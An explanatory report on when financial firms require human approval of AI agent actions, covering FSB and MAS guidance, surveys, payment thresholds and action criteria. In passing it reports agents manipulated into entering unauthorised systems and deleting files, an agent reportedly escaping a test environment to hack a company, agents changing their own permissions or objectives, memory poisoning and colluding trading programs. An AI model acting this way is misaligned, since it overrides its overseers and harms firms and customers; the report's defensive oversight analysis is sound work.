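# When a Human Must Intervene in Decisions Made by AI Agents in Finance

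## Agents in finance and the ways a human can intervene

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a payment system, a trading platform or a customer database. Banks, insurers and trading firms use agents to search documents, write software and investigate suspicious transactions, and a few let them move money. Clients have long given brokers and fund managers authority to act for them. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a November 2026 speech about a "new age of delegation", in which Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, made this point. Hall also described a long-standing danger of delegation, that whoever acts on your behalf may not pursue what you want.

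One safeguard is mandatory intervention, a rule that an action cannot start or continue until a named human has decided on it. The trigger is the condition that sends an action to the human, such as an amount, a type of action or an unfamiliar payee.

### What separates an agent from a scoring model

Financial firms used AI long before they had agents. A credit-scoring model takes a fixed set of facts about an applicant, such as income and payment history, and returns a number, which a loan officer or a simple program compares with a cut-off. The model cannot find another document, write to the applicant or release the money. According to Han (2026) in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, agents add to the language models inside them the ability to break a goal into tasks, use outside tools and data, track their progress from step to step, and revise the plan as they go.

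An agent works out at least part of its sequence of steps for itself, whereas a conventional model follows steps that people fixed in advance, even when it acts automatically. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes several banks whose conventional models already approve or decline credit applications. Because an agent chooses some of its own steps, testing a finished sequence on past cases covers less of what it might do next. Han adds that many firms chain several agents together, each passing its output to the next, and that rearranging the chain can change the financial result even when the underlying model stays the same. A firm's approval of the model therefore does not cover the whole system.

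For oversight, the most useful distinction is between advice and action. Sisodia (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* that someone can check a drafted memo before using it, whereas a system that submits an order has already changed the state of the world.

### The ladder of authority

Han distinguishes four levels of authority a firm can give an agent. The table adapts Han's examples for lending, trading and anti-money-laundering work, in which investigators follow up alerts about money that may be linked to crime. The last row applies the same levels to paying suppliers.

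| | Assist | Recommend | Act with approval | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Retrieves the applicant's credit data | Recommends loan terms | Issues terms that a loan officer has approved | Approves, refuses or prices the loan |
| Trading | Retrieves market data | Proposes trades | Submits orders that a trader has approved | Executes trades and adapts them |
| Anti-money-laundering | Retrieves evidence about an alert | Recommends closing or escalating it | Closes or escalates it once an investigator agrees | Monitors transactions and acts on them |
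| Payments | Matches an invoice to an order | Proposes a payment | Pays once a named employee approves | Pays |

A human decides at both the second and third levels, but the levels differ in who carries out the decision. At the second level, the agent only recommends and an employee makes the payment, so the agent needs no access to the payment system. At the third, the agent makes the payment after a human approves it, so it does need access, and the approval step is what prevents it from paying without permission. If someone configures that step badly, the agent is in effect operating at the fourth level, even though nobody chose to put it there.

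The same model can work at any of these levels, but the level determines how much the firm must be able to show afterwards. When a credit agent summarises an applicant's file, a human reviewer still makes the lending decision and can explain it. When the agent refuses the loan, the firm needs records good enough to explain and reconstruct the refusal. Han defines the "Verifiability Gap" as the verification that the agent's authority requires minus the verification that the surviving records allow, or zero if the records suffice. In one of Han's experiments, on credit data, a routine refresh of the model moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lending threshold. An auditor with only the refreshed model could not have reproduced the earlier refusal. The experiment shows that a firm can lose the reasons for a decision without anyone making a mistake, but not how often this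 happens in working banks.

A firm can apply different levels of human oversight to an agent's different tasks. For example, it can let the agent retrieve invoices and pay small bills on its own but require approval for larger payments. The agent's mandate is the document that sets out these limits, including what the agent may do, for whom, with which tools and up to what amount.

### The forms of human involvement

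While the ladder describes the agent's role, section 3.7 of the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) June 2026 consultation lists several common forms of human oversight. The FSB presents these as options and does not intend them as an international standard.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve every decision the AI makes before the agent carries it out, which is a form of prior approval. The FSB considers this suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives the approval of a health insurance claim as an example.

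Much depends on what the person approves. One large bank in the FSB's report runs an agent that looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud analysts approve each new rule before it takes effect, but not each payment the rule then examines. This is probably the only way the arrangement could work, because the bank processes millions of payments a day. The FSB credits the agent with contributing to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier.

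A human on the loop intervenes periodically or only when necessary. The FSB's example is a chatbot that handles routine enquiries and alerts staff when it detects frustration or cannot handle a request. This saves a lot of labour, but it depends on the agent alerting staff when it should, and an agent that reports high confidence in a wrong payment will not do so.

A human in command decides how much autonomy the AI should have, sets its guardrails and manages its overall effect. The FSB intends this form of oversight for highly autonomous systems, including agents. The human in command is responsible for writing an agent's mandate.

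A kill switch lets a human halt or constrain the system. It can shut the system down completely, as firms can already do with algorithmic trading, or gradually return it from autonomous to human operation. It stops further payments without reversing those already made. Contestability comes later still and gives the person affected a way to appeal to a human, as when a customer challenges the refusal of a loan. This works best when the injured party knows about the error and has a reason to complain. A supplier who is paid twice may not know about the error or have any reason to complain.

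The FSB also lists "AI-in-the-loop", in which AI helps people with oversight, for example by raising alerts for humans to handle. The FSB suggests that firms may need this as they use more AI applications.

These forms offer different degrees of protection. Prior approval always delays an action until a human decides. With a human on the loop, intervention is mandatory only if the agent must wait for an answer after raising the alert. A firm can combine them, with a human in the loop for large payments, a human on the loop for small ones and a kill switch for both.

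### How far firms have delegated

The newest detailed figures from supervisors come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to do so within a year. Firms could report more than one kind of use:

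- 80% used agents to support decisions;
- 46% had agents that could execute actions within predefined rules;
- 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions;
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, acting with limited human involvement in real time.

The last figure may leave out some firms whose agents act without asking, because an agent that executes within predefined rules may also act without anyone approving the individual step. The rules confine such an agent more narrowly than a broadly autonomous one. The survey suggests that firms keep agents away from the most sensitive work. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use them for activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. Legal 500 cautions that the results describe only the firms that took part.

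An older figure of 2%, still in circulation, comes from the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). According to Sisodia, 55% of the AI use cases in that survey involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The 2024 figure is a share of use cases of every kind of AI, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms and concerns agents, so the match between them is not evidence that the level of autonomy has stayed the same.

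Large trading firms are similarly cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report of 13 November cited in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The Chinese report also describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which trading programs that never communicated could still drift into manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to one another. A person approving orders one at a time might miss this because each order could look normal.

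Estimates of how many financial firms in Hong Kong use AI agents vary. The securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026 and found that 30% used agents and another 25% were piloting them, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. Some of this use involved trading, but most of the tasks listed were ones like finding information, drafting and software development. A study from the Hong Kong Academy of Finance found that 13% of financial institutions used agents and 56% planned to, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*. Part of the difference is probably because the regulator surveyed large groups.

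Industry surveys report more autonomy. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. The gap between this figure and the British 2% very likely arises because "autonomy" covers much more in one survey than in the other. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) covers 1,754 business and government leaders across industries, and 21% said their organisations let agents initiate financial transactions. Only 65% could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access.

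IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders in which 41% reported using agentic AI and 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. Yet 42% lacked a defined kill switch for models that cross preset limits. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, took part in the research, so the forecast calls for some caution. The kill switch figure is harder to dismiss because it describes current practice.

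### The example agent and the two meanings of materiality

To make the choices concrete, suppose a company uses an agent to handle its supplier payments. Each month the agent proposes 10,000 payments worth a total of €48.2 million. All figures for this example are illustrative.

| Size of payment (illustrative) | Payments a month | Average payment | Monthly total | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
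| Under €1,000 | 7,000 | €300 | €2.1 million | 4% |
| €1,000 to €10,000 | 2,400 | €4,000 | €9.6 million | 20% |
| €10,000 to €100,000 | 550 | €30,000 | €16.5 million | 34% |
| Above €100,000 | 50 | €400,000 | €20.0 million | 41% |

Suppose also that 0.2% of the payments are wrong, or 20 a month, and that the company permanently loses 40% of the money in a wrong payment. A human review costs €12. Reviewers stop 70% of the wrong payments they review (their catch rate).

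People discussing such an agent may use "material" in two senses. One is use-case materiality, which is how much harm the whole application could do. Supervisors use it to decide how strict the application's controls should be. The FSB asks firms to consider how important an application is to their viability, critical operations and legal obligations. It treats risk separately, because an agent with an unimportant task may still have access to sensitive data and cause serious harm with it. Firms should repeat both assessments as use of the application grows.

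The materiality threshold, by contrast, applies to actions. It is the amount or exposure above which an action, or a set of linked actions, must go to a human. Linked actions are counted together because twenty payments of €900 to one supplier, each of which looks trivial on its own, add up to €18,000.

Confusing the two senses leads to rules that require too much human review or too little. The example agent handles €48.2 million a month, so the company may well rate the application as highly material, but that does not mean someone must approve every €300 invoice. Even if the application were rated low, it would not be sensible to release a €400,000 payment without a person checking it.

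### Why neither extreme works

Having a person review every payment costs the company €120,000 a month on the illustrative figures, and each payment waits until someone reaches it. The delay may matter as much as the wages. An insurer in the FSB's report needs about 4,000 preliminary underwriting assessments a month and uses AI to draft them. A draft now takes about 45 seconds, while the manual process took one to three days. The underwriting team still reviews the drafts, so the client benefits from the faster drafting only if the drafts do not then wait in a queue for review.

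If nobody reviews any payments and errors are equally likely in payments of every size, the example agent permanently loses an average of €38,560 a month, which is much less than the cost of reviewing everything. But losses can vary widely around that average. One wrong payment of €400,000 would cost €160,000. Errors may also come in runs. If a supplier's record holds the wrong bank details, the agent can send every payment for that supplier to the wrong account until someone notices, which is likely to take longer than making the payments.

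Supervisors and firms both doubt that a person can check everything an agent does. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, addressed central bankers in June in *Agents of change* (2026). FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports Breeden's view that firms probably cannot count on a person to approve every action. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records similar doubts from banks and insurers at meetings in late 2025, where several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. Firms have an interest in lighter checks, but Breeden does not share that interest, and the arithmetic of the example also supports the doubts. Someone must therefore choose which of the 10,000 payments a person has to see, and legislators have already made part of that choice for some kinds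 of financial decision.

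## Where laws and supervisors already ask for a human

A firm deciding where an agent needs human approval has to start with the law of each country where it operates. Data protection, consumer credit, anti-money-laundering and AI laws may all apply to an agent's actions, but a rule written for loans may not apply to supplier payments. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which issues international guidance, states that firms adopting its practices must still meet local legal and regulatory requirements.

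The effect of a law that gives a human a role depends largely on when the human acts and who has to ask. Suppose an agent refuses a loan. If the law requires a human decision by default, a loan officer must make the decision before the refusal goes out. If the law only lets applicants ask for a human afterwards, the refusal stands in the meantime, and those who do not know of the right never get a human review. Only the default rule makes intervention mandatory. A later review can still help a loan applicant because the lender can reverse the refusal, but it does much less for someone whose money has already gone to a fraudster.

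The firm also needs to know what legally counts as the decision. If an agent recommends refusals and staff follow nearly every one, the agent may in effect be making the decisions.

### What makes oversight meaningful

The FSB's June 2026 draft offers a test that a firm can apply in any jurisdiction. Oversight is meaningful if the people doing it have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and nominal otherwise.

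Suppose an employee approves the example agent's payments. If the screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount, the employee cannot notice that the bank account has changed. An employee who notices the change but cannot hold the payment without finding a manager lacks authority. If the company judges the employee by the number of payments cleared per hour, the employee has little incentive to look closely. Any of these faults could turn approval into a formality, even though the records would show that a human approved every payment.

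To prevent this, the FSB suggests that firms use performance measures that reward good oversight decisions, track when people override the AI, and investigate reviewers who consistently approve whatever the agent recommends. The last check is hard to use when errors are rare. On the illustrative figures, 2 in every 1,000 of the example agent's payments are wrong, so a perfect reviewer would approve 998 and a reviewer who never looked would approve all 1,000. To tell the two apart, the company would need to know which payments were wrong.

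The FSB also says that firms should assign monitoring of a deployed system to staff who did not design or develop it, record who is responsible at each stage, and train those people for that stage. When a firm buys its AI from outside, it should check whether its own staff can oversee the product effectively. If the supplier will do some of the oversight, the firm should find out how much, including when the supplier releases a new version. In Han's credit experiment, a routine model refresh pushed an applicant's score across the lending threshold, which suggests why updates deserve this attention.

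### Controls on what an agent may do

For agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' money, the FSB draft lists three controls:

- human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value;
- no direct access to payment systems, so that a human has to carry out the payment;
- an audit trail of the agent's transactions.

Dual authorisation normally requires approval from two people. The second control keeps the agent at the "recommend" level of the ladder of authority, which is safer but requires more labour. The audit trail does not stop anything by itself, but without one a firm may struggle to work out what went wrong.

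The FSB's draft does not give a figure for "a certain value", so limits of €100,000 and €10,000 are both consistent with it. On the illustrative figures, the higher limit would send 50 of the example agent's payments to a human each month, and the lower limit would send 600.

Some dangerous actions involve no payment, so a payment limit would not catch them. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. Under the FSB's draft, a firm sets boundaries for such cases by defining which actions it prohibits and which need human approval at a checkpoint, including high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original scope.

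A checkpoint works only if the agent cannot bypass it. An agent with broad access to a firm's systems might take a forbidden step without detecting that it has left its scope. The FSB therefore recommends "least privilege", giving an agent and any sub-agents only the permissions they need for their tasks. It also suggests monitoring which tools and records an agent uses. If the example agent started reading payroll files, someone should find out why, even if every payment it proposed was correct.

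The approvers' accounts need protection too. The FSB's draft describes a scenario from a British library of resilience exercises. In it, an attacker uses generative and agentic AI to get past a firm's internal controls, creates staff accounts and uses them for crimes such as unauthorised transactions. An attacker who created two accounts with approval rights might satisfy a dual authorisation rule without any real employee seeing the payment.

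The FSB suggests that firms define triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another, based on performance measures or user requests. If results get worse, the firm can review more of the agent's work or confine the agent to lower-risk tasks until the concern passes. If a supplier will not disclose enough about its product, the firm can require stricter approval for certain actions. If no such control brings the risk within acceptable limits, the firm may decide not to use the product.

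The FSB generally prefers firms to set performance thresholds before they see the results, though it acknowledges this may be harder with agents. One difficulty is that the firm has to judge the agent's steps as well as its final result. An agent could pay the right supplier the right amount after reading confidential files it had no reason to open. The FSB accepts that machines may do much of the active monitoring, but says firms and individuals remain accountable.

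### What changed in the final version

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. According to a Reuters article carried by CNA, the FSB had strengthened its recommendations on agents because of comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks agents bring. The article also mentions a series of incidents that had worried policymakers, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

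Two of the changes concern mandatory intervention. The FSB now says more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses, and advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The draft had already suggested approval for large transactions and high-risk steps, but only in a long list of measures that some firms take. The new advice applies more generally. A firm that follows it has to decide in advance which conditions will stop the agent, and can't rely only on telling staff to step in when something looks wrong.

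The FSB also dropped its draft suggestion that firms with a growing number of agents adapt their human resources controls and treat the agents as "synthetic employees". In the final report, it instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret assigned goals in unexpected ways.

Comparing agents with employees could easily mislead a firm that is setting approval limits. A manager who tells a new accounts clerk to clear all overdue invoices by Friday can expect the clerk to leave out any invoice the company is disputing. An agent given the same instruction might pay the disputed invoice to clear the list. An agent's good record over several months is also weaker evidence of how it will behave next month than a clerk's would be. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities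 can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A limit that suited an agent before an upgrade may therefore be too generous afterward.

The final practices remain voluntary, as DIGIT notes, and firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden judged from the June draft that the practices were still likely to influence supervisors, because they bring together expectations already emerging among major financial regulators. Skadden advises financial firms and so has some reason to stress this point, but Singapore offers some support for it.

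### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026, eight days before the FSB's final report. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, was also lead of the FSB's workstream on AI in July, when the Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, addressed its comments on the FSB draft to Ho in that role (GFMA, 2026).

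The guidelines cover all financial institutions in Singapore and all forms of AI, including agents. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that firms must keep an inventory of their AI uses, naming the people accountable, and must assess the risk of each use. This assessment of use-case materiality includes the possible consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy the system has.

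For low-risk uses like proofreading emails or summarising notes of internal meetings, a firm needs only basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects closer scrutiny and stronger controls for high-risk uses, such as deciding on credit or underwriting insurance, partly because errors there can unfairly deny people a financial product.

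Financial firms in Singapore have until 7 October 2027 to meet Sections 3 and 4 of the MAS guidelines and until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* says the first phase covers board oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over the AI life cycle and the firm's capability to run them. Human control of AI systems falls in the second phase, so a Singapore bank could be running agents for almost two years before MAS expects those controls to be fully in place.

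MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance agents need, so it will probably say more about when an agent must stop and ask a human. It has worked with the industry on more practical tools, including the SAFR framework, which Fintech News Singapore describes as a possible way to authorise agents' actions and call in a human while the agent is running.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary and not specific to finance. In May 2026, member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to turn it into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and how the government would ensure "meaningful human accountability" for agents that deal with the public. The written reply from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) describes the framework as guidance.

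### Principles or fixed rules

Financial firms tend to prefer this kind of flexible guidance. The Business Times reports that respondents to the MAS consultation strongly supported an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk.

The case against writing fixed limits or lists of permitted actions into law is reasonable. A payment of €10,000 is routine for a large manufacturer but could be the biggest of the year for a small broker, so a single legal limit would burden the manufacturer with pointless reviews and give the broker almost no protection. Agents also change quickly, so a list of permitted actions that legislators drew up this year could be out of date before it took effect. A firm might also assume that complying with a legal limit is enough, and stop looking for dangerous actions below it.

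The case for fixed rules rests mainly on incentives. A firm that sets its own limit saves the cost of every review it avoids, while customers or counterparties may bear part of any loss. A careful firm also pays for reviews that its competitors skip, a disadvantage that fixed rules remove. Fixed rules are easier to check because the supervisor only has to establish whether a human approved the payment. Under a principle such as "proportionate oversight", the supervisor and the firm can argue for months about whether the firm complied.

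Voluntary adoption has also left gaps. In a survey IT-Online described, many banking leaders had no defined kill switch, one of the simplest safeguards.

A supervisor could combine approaches by requiring every firm to write down, test and justify its triggers, while letting each firm set the amounts. This would answer the strongest objection to a single limit and still give the supervisor something definite to inspect. The FSB's final advice on risk-based triggers is similar, but firms are not obliged to follow it.

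The table lists what the FSB and MAS ask for. The FSB entries are voluntary practices or examples, and those from the June draft are labelled as such.

| Decision or action | Source | What the human does | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction above a value the firm chooses | FSB, June draft | Approves it, alone or with a second person | Before |
| High-risk action, or a step outside the agent's original scope | FSB, June draft | Approves it at a checkpoint | Before |
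| Payment by an agent without direct access to the payment system | FSB, June draft | Carries out the payment | At execution |
| Health insurance claim | FSB, June draft (example) | Approves the decision | Before |
| Refusal of a loan | FSB, June draft (example) | Hears the customer's appeal | Afterwards, on request |
| Any action that meets one of the firm's risk-based triggers | FSB, final report | Approves or rejects it | Before |
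| Credit decisions and insurance underwriting in Singapore | MAS guidelines | Oversees the AI under stricter controls | Depends on the firm's controls |

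## Actions that need a human whatever the amount

A payment limit misses actions that move no money, such as refusing a loan, filing a report with a regulator or changing the bank details a firm holds for a supplier. A firm should therefore first decide which kinds of action always need a human, then set payment limits for the rest.

Britain's FCA also looks first at what an agent does. Its main concern, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, is agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments. In *Response to Consultation*, its comments on the FSB's June draft, the consultancy Certavixx Technologies argues that sorting systems by what they are allowed to do stops a firm from escaping controls by calling its agent a "copilot" or a "workflow tool". Certavixx would gain from stricter rules on AI assurance,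 but its argument holds whether or not one trusts the company.

An amount works well as a trigger for human review when it caps the harm. A wrong payment of €300 loses at most €300, so the company can decide how many such losses it will tolerate. An action always needs a human if it has no amount, or if the harm could be much greater than the amount.

### A changed bank account

Suppose the company pays one supplier €8,000 a month and requires human approval for payments above €10,000. These figures, like all those for the example agent, are illustrative. An email arrives that seems to come from the supplier and gives a new bank account. The agent updates the supplier's record and sends the next payment there. The invoice is genuine, the amount matches the order, and the payment is €2,000 below the limit. The agent makes two more monthly payments to the new account before the real supplier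 asks where its money is.

By then the company has sent €24,000 to a fraudster and still owes the supplier €24,000. The example assumes that the company never recovers 40% of the money it sent, a loss of €9,600. If the fraudster emptied the account after each payment, the company could lose the whole €24,000.

Lowering the threshold to €5,000 would send these payments to a human, along with every other payment of that size, but it might not help much. A reviewer who sees a genuine invoice for the right amount has little reason to check the account number. The best time to intervene is when the agent proposes the change. A review costs €12 and catches 70% of errors, so it pays for itself if more than about 1 in 560 such changes would lead to a €9,600 loss. If the company would recover nothing, the break-even rate falls to 1 in 1,400.

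The reviewer should phone the supplier on a number the company held before the email arrived. A familiar voice on an incoming call is weak proof of identity because, according to the FSB draft, attackers use deepfakes to impersonate people with authority to approve large transactions.

### Five criteria

The changed bank account is one of several kinds of action that an amount limit handles badly. An action should go to a human if it meets any of these criteria:

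- nobody can reliably undo it;
- it has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person;
- it changes the agent's own permissions or limits;
- it falls outside the agent's mandate;
- it makes a statement the firm cannot take back, such as a regulatory filing.

If a firm instead scored each action on all five points and sent the high scorers to a human, a low score on one point would offset a very high score on another. Certavixx Technologies objects to this kind of averaging in its comments on controls, arguing that nothing elsewhere in a firm's governance can offset unrestricted access to customers' money or an untested emergency stop. The same reasoning applies to actions. An agent that raises its own payment limit has done something dangerous even if the change is easy to reverse and affects no customer.

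### Reversible on paper and in practice

The FSB draft warns that people may find it difficult or impossible to override or remedy an agent's unauthorised actions. A working paper attached to the Certavixx Technologies response defines reversibility as whether someone can reliably stop an action, correct it or compensate for it. The word "reliably" matters most, because many financial actions that are reversible in principle are much harder to reverse in practice.

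With an ordinary bank transfer, the company can ask its bank to recall the money, but the recipient's bank may need the account holder's consent to return it, and the account may be empty. An instant payment leaves less time, because the money arrives within seconds and the recipient can move it on before anyone notices the mistake. On a public blockchain, no bank can reverse a transfer once the network has confirmed it. The company has to rely on whoever controls the receiving account to send the money back, and a thief will not do that.

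The share of a wrong payment that a company never recovers therefore varies a lot, although the example assumes a fixed 40%. A company should calculate the figure from its own records, separately for each payment method and for honest mistakes and fraud. A supplier who is accidentally paid twice will often return the money or deduct it from the next invoice. A company that uses a single average will be too relaxed about new instant payments and too strict about payments to its regular suppliers.

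Compensation is also uncertain. Existing US law does not make an AI agent legally responsible when something goes wrong, so someone else has to bear the loss (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026). *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections for consumers who hand purchases to an agent as murky. A firm that calls an action reversible because it could claim the money back should know who would have to pay.

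Some harm also remains after a successful reversal. A trader can sell shares an agent bought by mistake, but only at the new price. A bank can reopen an account it closed wrongly, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment. Restoring a deleted file depends on having a backup that the agent could not also delete.

The first criterion, that an action is hard to undo, has to be read together with the cap on harm. Otherwise, if the example agent paid by instant transfer, the company would be back to reviewing all 10,000 payments. An instant payment of €300 may be irreversible, but the loss cannot exceed €300, so an amount limit can deal with it. The harm from deleting the only record of what customers agreed to has no such cap. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) is stricter and requires every autonomous act to be authorised, audited and reversible. For payments,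 this would rule out most of what makes an agent useful, and the paper proposes a design without measured results.

### Harm to people, permissions, mandates and statements

The second criterion covers decisions such as refusing a loan or closing an account. The law already reserves some of these decisions for humans or lets people challenge them. The amount is a poor guide here because it measures what the firm could lose rather than how the customer could be harmed. For example, a customer may receive their wages in an account that holds only €40.

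Whether a decision grants or refuses a request matters too. An insurer could let an agent pay a straightforward claim in full, because the customer gets what they asked for and the insurer knows the most it can lose. Refusing the same claim could leave a family without money for repairs. Certavixx Technologies suggests that the FSB publish a case study of an agentic claims process in which a human must approve refusals, which is about the right place to require human approval.

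Fraud controls need an exception to prior human approval. Freezing a card can strand someone abroad, so it arguably has a serious effect, but waiting for approval could give a thief time to empty the account. The agent should freeze the card at once, and a human should have to decide within a few hours whether the freeze continues.

The third criterion, changes to the agent's own permissions, protects all the others, because a €10,000 limit doesn't constrain an agent that can raise it to €50,000. It should also apply when an agent gives itself a new tool, edits the list of approvers, switches off its log, or creates a second agent with wider access. Changes to stored instructions should count too, since the FSB draft notes that agents can modify their own objectives and that attackers can influence agents over time by planting false information in their memory.

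For these actions, approval alone may be too weak. A safer arrangement lets the agent only request wider permissions, while a human with separate access makes the change. Goujon's design similarly divides proposing, deciding and executing among separate components, so that the component that proposes an action cannot widen the set of authorised actions. An agent should, however, be free to reduce its own permissions.

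Changing a supplier's bank details also partly meets this criterion. If an agent may pay only the accounts on file, the file is in effect a list of permissions, and an agent that can edit the file can pay anyone.

The fourth criterion, actions outside the mandate, is the hardest to apply, although it looks the most obvious. The FSB's final report, as quoted by PYMNTS, warns that highly autonomous agents may act "unpredictably or outside intended boundaries". An agent may not detect that it has left its scope, so the firm has to build the mandate into the settings of the payment system and other tools, which then block anything the firm has not expressly permitted. A list of prohibitions is weaker because someone has to think of every bad action in advance.

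The last criterion concerns statements. A bank can correct a regulatory return, but the regulator may already have acted on the wrong figures. A listed company that publishes a false profit figure cannot reverse the trades investors made before the correction. The criterion should cover only statements that commit the firm or on which the recipient is entitled to rely. Read literally, it would again cover too much, because ordinary emails cannot be recalled either. An agent can still draft the statements covered, but a named employee approves the final text, including any figures the agent changed after an earlier review.

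### Applying the criteria

The working paper in the Certavixx Technologies response sorts systems into four tiers by authority. Agents that take reversible actions within preset limits, such as routing cases, are in the third tier. Payments, treasury operations and customer messages with legal effect are in the fourth, for which the paper recommends dual control and senior approval. The tiers are based on the materiality of the use case, so the example agent's €300 and €400,000 invoices fall in the same tier.

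The table sorts actions instead. It assumes that the firm permits the agent to do the work in question unless the row states otherwise.

| Action | Criteria it meets | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice to a supplier whose bank details have not changed | None | Nothing, unless the amount requires it |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Hard to undo; widens permissions | Confirms with the supplier, then approves |
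| Refusing a loan | Serious effect on a person | Makes the decision |
| Closing a customer's account | Serious effect on a person; hard to undo in practice | Makes the decision |
| Freezing a card on suspicion of fraud | Serious effect on a person | Decides soon afterwards whether to continue |
| Paying an insurance claim in full | None | Nothing, unless the amount requires it |
| Refusing a claim, or settling it on condition that the customer gives up further claims | Serious effect on a person; the settlement is hard to undo | Makes the decision |
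| Rebalancing a portfolio within agreed ranges | None | Nothing, unless the exposure requires it |
| Buying a type of asset the client has not agreed to | Outside the mandate | Obtains the client's consent or rejects it |
| Raising its own payment limit | Changes its own permissions | Makes the change, using separate access |
| Filing a regulatory report | Statement the firm cannot take back | Approves the final text |

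Claims and portfolios each appear in more than one row because the usual names for these tasks cover some actions that need a human and some that don't. "Settling claims", for example, includes both paying a customer in full and persuading a customer to accept less. Treating these as one task would force a firm either to review thousands of harmless payments or to let the agent bargain with injured people unsupervised.

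### Permitted steps that add up to something nobody permitted

Deciding which single actions need a human is not enough, because an agent can take only permitted steps and still reach a result that no one would have approved. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes financial decisions as sequences of gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and monitoring what follows.

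If the company lets the example agent create small purchase orders, record deliveries and pay invoices that match an order and a delivery, the agent can buy goods without any person knowing whether they exist. A forged delivery note might be enough to make it pay for goods that never arrived. Accounts departments have long prevented this by splitting the steps between people. A company that adds an agent's permissions one at a time could remove that split without noticing, because each permission saves staff time and looks harmless on its own.

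Investments can drift in a similar way. If an agent is allowed to shift up to 2% of a portfolio from bonds to shares each week, it can move 20% in ten weeks. A client who agreed to a cautious portfolio would then have a much riskier one, even though each trade was small.

Errors are also more likely in long sequences. The FSB draft notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. If an agent takes 300 steps and gets each right 99.9% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. This is only a rough guide, because errors may not be independent and an agent may correct some of its own. Still, it shows why good results on single steps are weak evidence about the whole task.

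A firm might respond by listing forbidden combinations. This soon becomes unmanageable, since 20 permitted actions give 400 possible ordered pairs and 8,000 ordered sequences of three, counting repeats. It is usually easier to write a rule about the state that the steps must not produce:

- no payment may go to an account unless a human has confirmed the account since its last change;
- no payment may go out unless someone other than the agent has recorded the delivery;
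- no trade may take a portfolio outside the range the client agreed to, whatever last week's position was.

The first rule would have stopped the €24,000 loss even if the agent had changed the account months before paying. It would also work if one agent made the change and another made the payment, which a rule about a single agent's actions might not cover. The payment system has to store the date of the last human confirmation where no agent can edit it.

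Splitting a task between two agents gives less protection than splitting it between two people, because both agents may run on the same model and accept the same forged delivery note. Certavixx Technologies similarly says that using AI to monitor AI loses much of its value if the monitor shares models or data with the system it checks. The consultancy also wants firms to test sequences of actions and how components interact, as well as each component separately. The company could, for example, give a copy of the agent its full permissions in a test environment and have staff try to make it pay an account that nobody has confirmed.

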